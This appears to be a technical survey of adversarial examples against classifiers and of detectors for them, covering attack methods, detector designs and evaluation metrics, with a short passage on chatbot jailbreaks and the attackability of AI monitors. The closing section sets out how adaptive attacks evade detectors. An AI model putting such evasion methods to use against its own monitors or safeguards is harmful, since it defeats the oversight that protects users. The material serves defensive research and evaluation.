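# Detecting adversarial attacks on learned systems and withstanding the ones that go undetected

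## What adversarial attacks are and why detection and robustness are pursued together

Adversarial attacks are attempts to make a machine learning system fail by feeding it deliberately altered inputs, called adversarial examples. These inputs often look ordinary. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a picture of a panda but misidentifies a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases with more at stake, in which altered images have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

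Defenders want to detect the manipulation so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. They also want the system to be robust, meaning that it answers correctly when the manipulation goes undetected.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input, a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Much of the early work used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input is 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for each label and returns the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until its labels match the known labels of a large set of examples.

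Each picture is then a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. A decision boundary is where two labels tie for the highest score. The margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest, shrinks to zero there. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) draw the true boundary and the one a model has learned from a limited number of examples on the same diagram. The two differ slightly, so the model misclassifies the points that lie between them, and an attacker tries to find such points near a given input. They add that in spaces of many dimensions every example lies close to a boundary, so the attacker seldom has to change the input much.

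### From spam filters to the gradient sign

Spammers understood adversarial attacks before most machine learning researchers did. They disguised words that filters penalised and added words from legitimate mail. Academic papers on the contest between spammers and filters go back to at least 2004. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017, turned the practice into a general method. Its main target was software that recognises malicious PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker was only allowed to add keywords. Against a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and sums the results, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. This simple attack raised the count of the most heavily weighted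 keyword to its maximum, then moved on to the next.

In the same experiment, neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, but this was due to a weakness in the first attack. It relied on the slope of the networks' scores, which were nearly flat across large regions of the input space. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the bulk of the legitimate ones, the attack fooled the networks too.

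Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the effect in image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a label they chose. With an average distortion of 0.0065 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, they got a leading image classifier of the time to label a series of photographs "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On one small network for handwritten digits, crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. The crafted images also fooled other models, some trained on entirely separate data, though the success rate ranged from 2% to 87% in one set of pairings.

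*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a linear classifier takes 100 pixels and answers "7" when their weighted sum is positive and "3" when it is negative. Every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5, and a certain picture of a seven scores +2. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.05 lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative weight by that amount. Each change reduces the sum by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so all 100 reduce it by 2.5. The score drops from +2 to −0.5, and the answer changes to "3". If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the sum would typically have shifted by about 0.25.

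In general, changing each of n pixels by ε shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though each pixel still changes by only ε. If the same classifier had 10,000 pixels, changing each one by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, would move the score by almost 20.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and keeps only the sign for each pixel:

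η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to add, θ the model's weights, x the input and y its correct label. Computing the attack takes a single pass through the network. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised a linear model's error in telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The threat model

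Whether a system is robust depends on the attacker it faces. A threat model describes that attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by these three properties, as well as by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs.

An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Biggio and colleagues argue that a sensible attacker will not stop just across the decision boundary, because the defender could undo such an attack by slightly adjusting the threshold. Their attacker therefore tries to make the model misclassify the input with high confidence.

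Defenders usually describe what an attacker can do with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they assume the attacker can make, measured by a stated distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, as in the example above. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ0 count is the number of pixels that differ. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues used the number of added keywords. A budget makes sense only for a particular kind of data. Goodfellow and colleagues justify 0.25 for handwritten digits by arguing that each pixel is effectively either ink or no ink and that people can easily read the altered digits. In their demonstration on photographs, they used 0.007.

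None of these distances is a good measure of what people notice. Joysula Rao of IBM said this about ℓ2 at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (2019). At the same event, Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described attackers who alter the surface of a physical object, rather than the image file, so that a classifier mislabels the object from every angle. Researchers still use budgets because they make robustness measurable, but a guarantee for a given ε doesn't cover larger changes.

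A white-box attacker knows the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Without that access, some black-box attackers send the target many queries and estimate the gradient from its replies, while others train a substitute model, attack it, and rely on the same attack working on the target. Keeping the model secret gives the defender only limited protection. With only 100 files from which to build a substitute, Biggio and colleagues evaded their targets nearly as often as with full knowledge. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, including any detector.

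All of these attacks happen after training, when the model is in use. An attacker with access to the training data can also use data poisoning, which corrupts what the model learns. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input later activates.

### Risk, robust risk and rejection

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the definitions in their cleanest form. Let f be the classifier, x an input drawn at random from the data the system will meet, and y its correct label. The risk is the ordinary error rate:

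R(f) = Pr( f(x) ≠ y )

Robust risk allows an attacker to replace each x with the worst point x̂ within distance ε, and takes the expected error after that:

R(f, ε) = Pr( f(x̂) ≠ y for at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε )

An input counts as an error if the model misclassifies even one point within the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is one minus the fraction of inputs that count as errors.

Nobody can try every x̂, so an experiment with a particular attack gives only a lower bound on robust risk. For the linear model of threes and sevens, the gradient sign gives the worst possible change, so the robust risk on those test pictures is exactly 99%. For the deeper network, 89.4% is only a lower bound, which a better attack could raise. An upper bound requires a proof. A result is called certified when the proof covers every attack within the budget, including untried ones.

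A detector classifies inputs as acceptable or as ones that have been manipulated or should not be answered. Its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold, so a defender can lower either rate by letting the other rise. Neither rate therefore means much without the other. Biggio and colleagues faced the same trade-off with malware classifiers, and they held false positives at 0.5% and reported how many malicious files got through. Even at that rate, a service that handles a million clean files a day would flag 5,000 of them.

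When a detector flags an input, the system can reject it by returning no answer. Tramèr defines a robust risk with detection for such systems. An input counts as safe if the system labels the clean version correctly and, for every change within the budget, either labels the changed input correctly or rejects it. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so a system cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

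Suppose a system labels 950 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly. For 600 of them, the label stays correct under every change within the budget. For another 200, some changes would fool the classifier, but the detector rejects all of those changes. Robust accuracy is 60%, and robust accuracy with detection is 80%. For the remaining 150, an attacker can cause a wrong answer that the detector doesn't reject. The 600 are cases of mitigation, which means giving the correct output on a manipulated input whether or not anyone noticed the manipulation. For the 200, a successful defence may still leave the user without an answer.

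### Why defenders want both

A detector needs a robust model behind it because it misses attacks, and Tramèr notes that researchers have broken many published detectors. Even when the detector catches an attack, the system may still have to make a decision. For example, a car that rejects its camera's view of a road sign must still either brake or drive on. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can also provoke rejections on purpose.

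Some attacks also succeed against a hardened model. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacks generated against it, and cut the error rate on gradient-sign attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large gain, but against a crude one-step attack. The hardened model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%, so rejecting only low-confidence answers would have let many of them pass.

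Researchers therefore pursue detection and robustness together, in the hope that a detector will stop some attacks that would fool the model and the model will withstand some that the detector misses. The combined protection may be less than the sum of the two, because an adaptive attacker can target both at once. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, warned the National Academies workshop that combining weak defences does not by default produce a strong one.

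That workshop, which the National Academies convened in December 2018 with funding from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had both aims in its title. Song asked, "How do we detect when a learning system has been fooled or compromised?" and then how to build more resilient systems with stronger guarantees. Song counted more than 100 defences proposed in the previous 18 months and considered none of them sufficient. The rapporteurs, Casola and Ali (2019), also tabulated individual speakers' expectations. Athalye expected provable defences and more principled evaluations in three to five years, and thought other questions, including what an adversarial example is, might take five to ten.

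By July 2026 the systems of most concern were chatbots and AI agents, and the typical attack was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreaks are usually not limited to a small ε, since a user may type anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, places robustness under building systems and detection under controlling them once they are built.

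They report that human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get around the safeguards of the most advanced systems, and that a single competition in 2025 collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems. They call adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". Techniques for provably bounding bad behaviour cannot yet give strong assurances about frontier models, although Athalye's three to five years are long over. Developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes, which matters a good deal when attackers have limited time. Robust risk does not measure this progress, because it counts an input as a failure whether the change that breaks it takes a minute or a month to find.

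Nearly all frontier systems now run with some form of monitoring. Casper and Mindermann describe monitors as useful but imperfect, and themselves open to attack. They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the system it watches, since trying to improve the system this way can make the monitor less reliable and so weaken detection.

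## Building a detector

A detector needs a measurable quantity that differs between clean and manipulated inputs. Researchers have looked for one inside the classifier, in how its output changes when the input is altered slightly, and in a user's earlier queries. Each choice depends on an assumption about how attackers behave.

Many of the tests used the same few attacks and the CIFAR-10 dataset, which contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The basic iterative method repeats the gradient sign attack in small steps and keeps the total change within ε. DeepFool estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps just across it. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation to find a very small change that produces the label the attacker wants, and one of its settings controls the classifier's confidence in that label. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker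 in these tests knew the classifier but took no account of the detector.

### A second network trained on attacks

The most direct approach treats detection as a classification problem. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a middle layer of an image classifier. This network takes the layer's output and returns a probability that the input is adversarial. They trained the classifier first, then attacked it to make one adversarial example from each training image. Next they froze the classifier's weights, so its accuracy on clean images stayed the same, and trained the small network to tell clean images from adversarial ones.

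The detector caught most of the changes, even though people could not see them. The test sets were half clean and half attacked, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that cut it below 10%. However, a detector that is right 90% of the time may still flag one clean picture in ten. Running the detector takes little extra computation because it reuses much of what the classifier has already computed. Training it takes much more, because it requires an attack on every training picture.

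A trained detector works only if future attacks resemble the ones in its training set. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the iterative attack also caught the one-step attack, and one trained on small changes also caught larger changes of the same kind. Neither result held in reverse. In one test on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the detector did no better than chance on the attack it had trained on. A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack reached 78% on the weaker one, so the weaker attack was detectable and the first detector's training had failed to find the pattern. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with access to the detector's gradients reduced its accuracy to near chance. Training on such attacks raised it to just over 70%.

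### Statistical tests on internal features

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues objected that nobody knows what share of possible attacks such a training set covers, so they looked for scores that depend on clean data instead. They started from the belief that natural pictures occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures. Moving along this surface changes what a picture shows. An adversarial perturbation changes the label without changing what the picture shows, so they assumed it must push the picture off the surface.

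They measured this in the classifier's last hidden layer, where they expected the surface to have a simpler shape. Write φ(x) for the list of numbers, called features, that this layer computes for an input x. If the classifier labels x as class t, the density score is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

where the sum runs over all training pictures xᵢ of class t. A training picture with very similar features adds almost 1, and a distant one adds almost nothing. A picture labelled "cat" with a low total therefore has features that few training cats share. The constant σ sets what counts as near.

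This score can fail when an adversarial example lands close to the surface of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. They left dropout on after training, ran each input through the network 50 times, and measured how much the outputs varied. With both scores, they reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST. AUROC, the area under a detector's trade-off curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 50% is no better than chance. The harmless inputs included pictures with random noise, which a detector should let through. Scoring an input takes 50 runs of the network and a comparison with every training picture of the predicted class.

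Density can also miss a difference in shape. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, drew a clean point and an adversarial one with the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The difference lay in how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points, and in a solid it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives the number of dimensions in which the data spread locally. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

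LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Four neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5, because their distances are all close to the largest one. For the two points in the drawing, the estimates were 1.53 for the clean one and 4.36 for the adversarial one. Ma and colleagues reason that an attacker can change every pixel and so uses directions in which natural pictures hardly vary. They compute the estimate at each layer and train a simple classifier on the results. To save time, they look for neighbours in a random batch of the training data, and 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 were enough. However, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found the method ineffective on adversarial examples crafted on a different model, which an attacker without access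 to the target might send.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced individual neighbours with a summary of each class. From the training pictures they compute the mean feature list μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

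M(x) = max_c [ −( f(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f(x) − μ_c ) ]

Here f(x) is the feature list of the input. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each deviation by how unusual it is. With a single feature of variance 4, a deviation of 6 from the mean counts as 6²/4 = 9. If the variance were 36, the same deviation would count as 1. An input far from every class mean gets a very negative score, and the detector flags it.

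The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that assigning each picture to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. Their full detector computes the score at several layers, because early layers sometimes separate attacks from normal inputs better than late ones. At each layer it first nudges the input in the direction that raises the score, which takes an extra gradient computation. It then adds up the layers' scores, using weights learned from examples of attacks.

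Lee and colleagues compared all three scores on CIFAR-10, but paired kernel density with the classifier's confidence instead of dropout. Each cell below gives two AUROCs in per cent, the first for a detector trained on the attack it was tested on and the second for a detector trained only on the one-step gradient sign attack.

| Attack in the test | Kernel density and confidence | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance |
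|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 82.3 / 16.2 | 96.3 / 95.4 | 99.6 / 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 81.1 / 76.8 | 88.5 / 71.9 | 91.6 / 78.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55.9 / 56.3 | 82.2 / 77.5 | 95.8 / 93.9 |

The 16.2% is far below chance, so this detector ranked the attacked pictures as less suspicious than the clean ones. This is probably because the iterative attack keeps changing the picture after the label has changed. Feinman and colleagues had plotted this for a few digits, and the density of the wrong class rose as the attack continued. The Mahalanobis distance held up best, but it too was much worse at detecting DeepFool when it had trained only on the one-step attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes the distance as a standard score and applies it to prompts for language models.

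### Comparing answers before and after a change

Pictures contain a lot of detail that a classifier does not need. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) removes some of it and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. One "squeezer" reduces the colour depth to i bits by multiplying each brightness value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounding to a whole number and dividing by 2ⁱ − 1 again. At 1 bit every pixel becomes black or white, so if an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the squeezer still turns it black. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated altered pixels. Another squeezer averages similar patches from different parts of the picture.

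Let g(x) be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels for input x. The score for one squeezer is the sum of the absolute differences between g(x) and g(squeezed x). It is 0 if squeezing leaves the probabilities unchanged and 2 if the classifier is certain of one label before squeezing and of another afterwards. The detector takes the highest score among its squeezers and rejects the input if that score exceeds a threshold.

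This example uses a classifier with three labels, a photograph of a ship, and a copy of the photograph that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels it "truck". The probabilities are invented, and the threshold is 1.14, about what Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

| Version of the picture | Ship | Truck | Plane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
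| Clean, 5-bit colour | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Clean, median smoothing | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Clean, patch averaging | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Attacked, original | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | |
| Attacked, 5-bit colour | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Attacked, median smoothing | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| Attacked, patch averaging | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

For the attacked picture, median smoothing gives a score of |0.05 − 0.78| + |0.93 − 0.14| + |0.02 − 0.08| = 1.58. This is the highest of the three scores and exceeds the threshold of 1.14, so the system rejects the picture. The clean picture's highest score is 0.40, so the system returns "ship".

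Suppose the attacker now makes larger changes, and the classifier still gives the wrong answer after smoothing. The probabilities are 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 before smoothing and 0.30, 0.66 and 0.04 after it, for a score of 0.62. If the other two squeezers score lower, the system returns "truck". A threshold of 0.6 would catch this attack, but the system would also reject every clean photograph that scores above 0.6.

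In the first attack, the smoothed copy still gets the label "ship", so a system could mitigate the attack by returning that label instead of rejecting the picture. Xu and colleagues found that median smoothing alone raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from 2% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 94.8% to 89.3%. They did not recommend a squeezer on its own as a defence.

Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds using only clean pictures, aiming for a false positive rate below 5%. Squeezing barely affects clean handwritten digits, so on MNIST a threshold of 0.0029 was enough, and the detector caught 98% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it caught about 85%, with false positive rates of 4.9% and 8.3%. Older, simpler attacks were the hardest to catch. On CIFAR-10 the detector found only 21% of successful one-step attacks and 55% of iterative ones, possibly because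 these make larger changes than squeezing can undo. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks bypassed the combined detector with little visible distortion. Feature squeezing needs no training beyond choosing a threshold, but each squeezer adds a run of the classifier.

*The Odds Are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses random noise instead. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "truck". The detector adds noise to the picture many times and records how each other label's score shifts relative to the score for "truck". On an adversarial example, noise tends to raise the true label's relative score by an unusual amount. The detector compares each shift with those on clean pictures for the same pair of labels and flags the input if any shift is too large. The label that gains most is then a good guess at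 the correct answer. This method assumes that noise disrupts the attacker's change to the picture, but an attacker can optimise the change to survive noise.

Detectors of this kind can also depend heavily on their settings. AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition, changes the network instead of the picture. It strengthens neurons associated with features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags the picture if the predicted identity changes. Its developers reported that it detected 85% to 98% of attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) reports only 19% to 66% at the default settings. Ma and Ye could reproduce the published figures exactly, but only by tuning one setting separately for almost every attack, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack in advance.

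The original test set contained only adversarial examples, so it could not reveal false positives. When Ma and Ye used a setting of 5 instead of the default 60 in one run, AmI caught every successful attack, but by their counts it also flagged 92% of the pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. A detector that flags nearly everything is useless, even though these pictures were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs.

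### Measuring how little push changes the answer

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces A²D, a detector that attacks each incoming picture and records the effort needed to change its label, such as the number of steps. Many attacks stop soon after they cross a decision boundary, so the pictures they produce lie close to it and a small change can move them back across. If clean pictures typically take 40 steps and a new one takes 3, the detector flags it.

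A²D's assumption fails when the attacker keeps going past the boundary. An attacker who aims for a confident mistake, as in Biggio and colleagues' work, ends up well inside the wrong region, where the effort needed to change the label again may look normal. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this. Going deeper usually takes a larger change to the picture, so a tight perturbation budget or a hardened model makes it harder. A²D may also flag clean pictures that are ambiguous and lie near a boundary. It takes a lot of computation too, since the defender has to attack every input.

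### Watching the sequence of queries

A black-box attacker may send the classifier thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A stateful detector keeps a record of past queries and looks for such a series. The idea predates its use on adversarial images. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, took it from digital watermarking, where attackers query a watermark detector repeatedly to learn how to remove a hidden mark. They used it to protect decision trees, a simple kind of model, against attackers who try to reconstruct them from their answers.

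*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applied the idea to image classifiers. A separate network converts each query into a code, a short list of numbers, and is trained to give similar pictures similar codes. The system averages the distances between the new code and the nearest few from the same user's earlier queries. If the average is too small, it flags the account, and the operator can ban it.

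The detector therefore works only if the attacker needs many similar queries and sends them from few accounts. It can't detect an attacker who develops the adversarial example on a substitute model and sends only the finished image. It also needs more storage and more computation for searching as the number of users and queries grows. A detector that examines single inputs could add evidence by flagging an attacker's failed attempts. Feature squeezing, one such detector, flagged 20% to 25% of the attacks that did not fool the classifier, well above its false positive rates.

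Feng, Hooda and colleagues tested later versions of stateful detection in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). These versions reject a query that is too similar to an earlier one. The researchers first sent queries and used the rejections to work out how far apart two pictures had to be, then adjusted existing attacks to keep that distance. The attacks' success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within a reasonable number of queries.

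### Training histories and computation traces

Developers can save a copy of a network after each pass through the training data. They normally discard these copies, but some newer detectors use them. In *From Pixels to Trajectory*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) send every input through all the copies and the final model. They measure how far each copy's answer differs from the final model's, which gives a curve of about 100 values for a typical image classifier. A small network compresses the curve to suppress noise, and a Fourier transform converts the result into frequencies. An anomaly detector then decides whether the result is normal. It is trained only on clean inputs, so nobody has to choose example attacks in advance. The method relies on the assumption that an adversarial example designed for the final model gets unusual answers from the earlier copies.

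Gao and colleagues tested their detector, TRAIT, on pictures, sound, text and numerical forecasting, using 12 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96.4% to 99.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Where they could set the size of the attack, they limited changes to 8/255 or 16/255 per pixel. Several results are below the "more than 97%" that their summary reports for all scenarios, with temperature forecasts the lowest at 95.5%. Removing the Fourier transform reduced detection of one attack from 97.9% to 43.2%.

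Running the copies in parallel keeps the added delay to about 29% of the classifier's own running time, but the defender still has to store and run them all. Keeping only the first ten copies cut memory use by about 90% and still gave detection rates above 95% in two tests.

They also tested an attacker who had all the saved copies and tried to make the attacked picture's curve match the clean one. Under the strictest matching requirement, only 3.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, and TRAIT caught 95.2% of those, at a false positive rate of 2.4%. This is encouraging, but they adapted the one-step gradient sign method, and a single step gives an attacker little chance to both fool the classifier and match the curve. The result is therefore weak evidence of how TRAIT would perform against an attacker who adjusts the picture over hundreds of steps.

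*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records how a single input passes through the final model. It builds a graph whose nodes are neurons or groups of neurons, labelled with summaries of their activity, and whose edges carry the weights that connect them. It omits parts that respond only weakly or marks them as inactive. A second network, built to process graphs, learns to distinguish the graphs of clean inputs from those of attacks. This extends Metzen and colleagues' approach from one layer to the whole network, and it also needs attacks to train on.

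Ben Hmida and colleagues tested the detector against six attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they used 800 clean and 800 attacked pictures for training and 200 of each for testing. When they trained and tested on the same attack, accuracy was between 96.8% and 99%. At a false positive rate of 1%, or two of the 200 clean test pictures, the detector caught 89% to 99% of attacks. Their strongest evidence comes from training on white-box attacks and testing on black-box ones, or the reverse, where accuracy was 96.7% to 100%. The percentages in that test are all consistent with a sample of 30 attacked and 30 clean inputs, in which a single error would change the accuracy by 1.7 points. They also reported perfect detection on two malware classifiers, with one attack on each.

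The attacks on pictures could make unusually large changes, up to 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues considered a change of 32/255, or about 0.13, already visible to people. Metzen and colleagues found that larger changes are generally easier to detect, so NeuroTrace may be less accurate against the smaller changes that most other researchers test.

The method is also slow. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that extracting graphs in batches takes 15 to 25 milliseconds per picture, but in their end-to-end measurements each graph took 16 to 21 seconds. Each graph takes up 5.3 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes for the picture. They recommend the method for audits and investigations after an incident, where delay matters less. They have not yet tested it against an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

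## Measuring a detector and attacking it

Most of the detection rates in the previous section were measured against attackers who ignored the detector, and in many of the test sets half of the inputs were attacks. In use, attackers may know about the detector, and attacks may be rare. Either difference can make a detector with impressive test results a poor defence.

### Scoring the detector and the classifier as one system

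People who rely on the system see only its final output, which is a label or a rejection. Write f(x) = ⊥ when the system rejects x. Tramèr's robust risk with detection is then

R_det(f, ε) = Pr( f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} for at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε )

Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, but rejecting a changed one does not. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk.

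Many papers give only the detector's error rates. If both rates are for the same threshold, Tramèr turns them into an upper bound:

R_det(f, ε) ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error

The clean error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels. Suppose that, of 1,000 clean pictures, the classifier mislabels 50 and the detector flags 30. An attacker can change 80 of the pictures so that they fool the classifier and get past the detector. At most 160 pictures count as errors, so the risk is at most 16%, and robust accuracy with detection is at least 84%. The risk may be lower because the three groups can overlap. If 10 of the 30 flagged pictures are also mislabelled, at most 150 count as errors.

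The bound holds only if the 80 pictures include every picture that some attack within the budget could get through. If the researchers tried only one attack, a better one might succeed on 300, and the 84% would mean little.

An AUROC can't be converted in this way. It averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUROC of 95%. The first gives 90% of attacks a higher score than any clean input, but can't tell the other 10% from clean inputs at all. The second gives attacks the same distribution of scores as the most suspicious tenth of clean inputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of attacks and the second catches 10%. The AUROC also leaves out the classifier's own mistakes.

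*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Papers still commonly use AUROC as their main score. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC for five kinds of attack and separately tests the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

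### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the clean inputs. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 clean inputs, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. That share is higher only because clean inputs are much scarcer. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with a threshold chosen to flag 2% of clean ones. Fixing the false positive rate makes methods easier to compare, but the share of correct alarms would be much lower in a service where attacks are rare. If a detector with that false positive rate caught 90%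 of attacks, 98% of its alarms would be correct in the test, compared with 4% in the million-input example.

For nine out of ten alarms to be real in that example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Even measuring a rate this low is hard. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so a researcher would expect only one false alarm from the whole set.

How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. A bank might have staff check 10,890 payments to stop 900 frauds, but a driver would not accept a car that stopped for ten false alarms for every real one. Missed attacks matter too, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes seven attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

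### Attacking both parts at once

An ordinary attack looks for a change that raises the classifier's loss J. An adaptive attack on a system with a detector must also keep the suspicion score s low. The most direct way is to combine the two:

maximise J(x̂, y) − λ · s(x̂), subject to d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

The attacker follows the gradient of this sum in small steps, as in an ordinary iterative attack. Against feature squeezing, for example, the attacker would look for a picture that the classifier labels "truck" both before and after smoothing. *USAD* (2026) tests its own detector with such an objective, subtracting the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss.

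The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If it is too small, the attack fools the classifier but the detector flags it. If it is too large, the attacker's best option can be to leave the picture unchanged, which does not fool the classifier. Metzen and colleagues tried eleven settings of a similar weight against their detector. Two of them, 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, brought the detector's performance close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

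Some detectors have no usable gradient. For example, rounding colours to a few levels gives a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a detector uses random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

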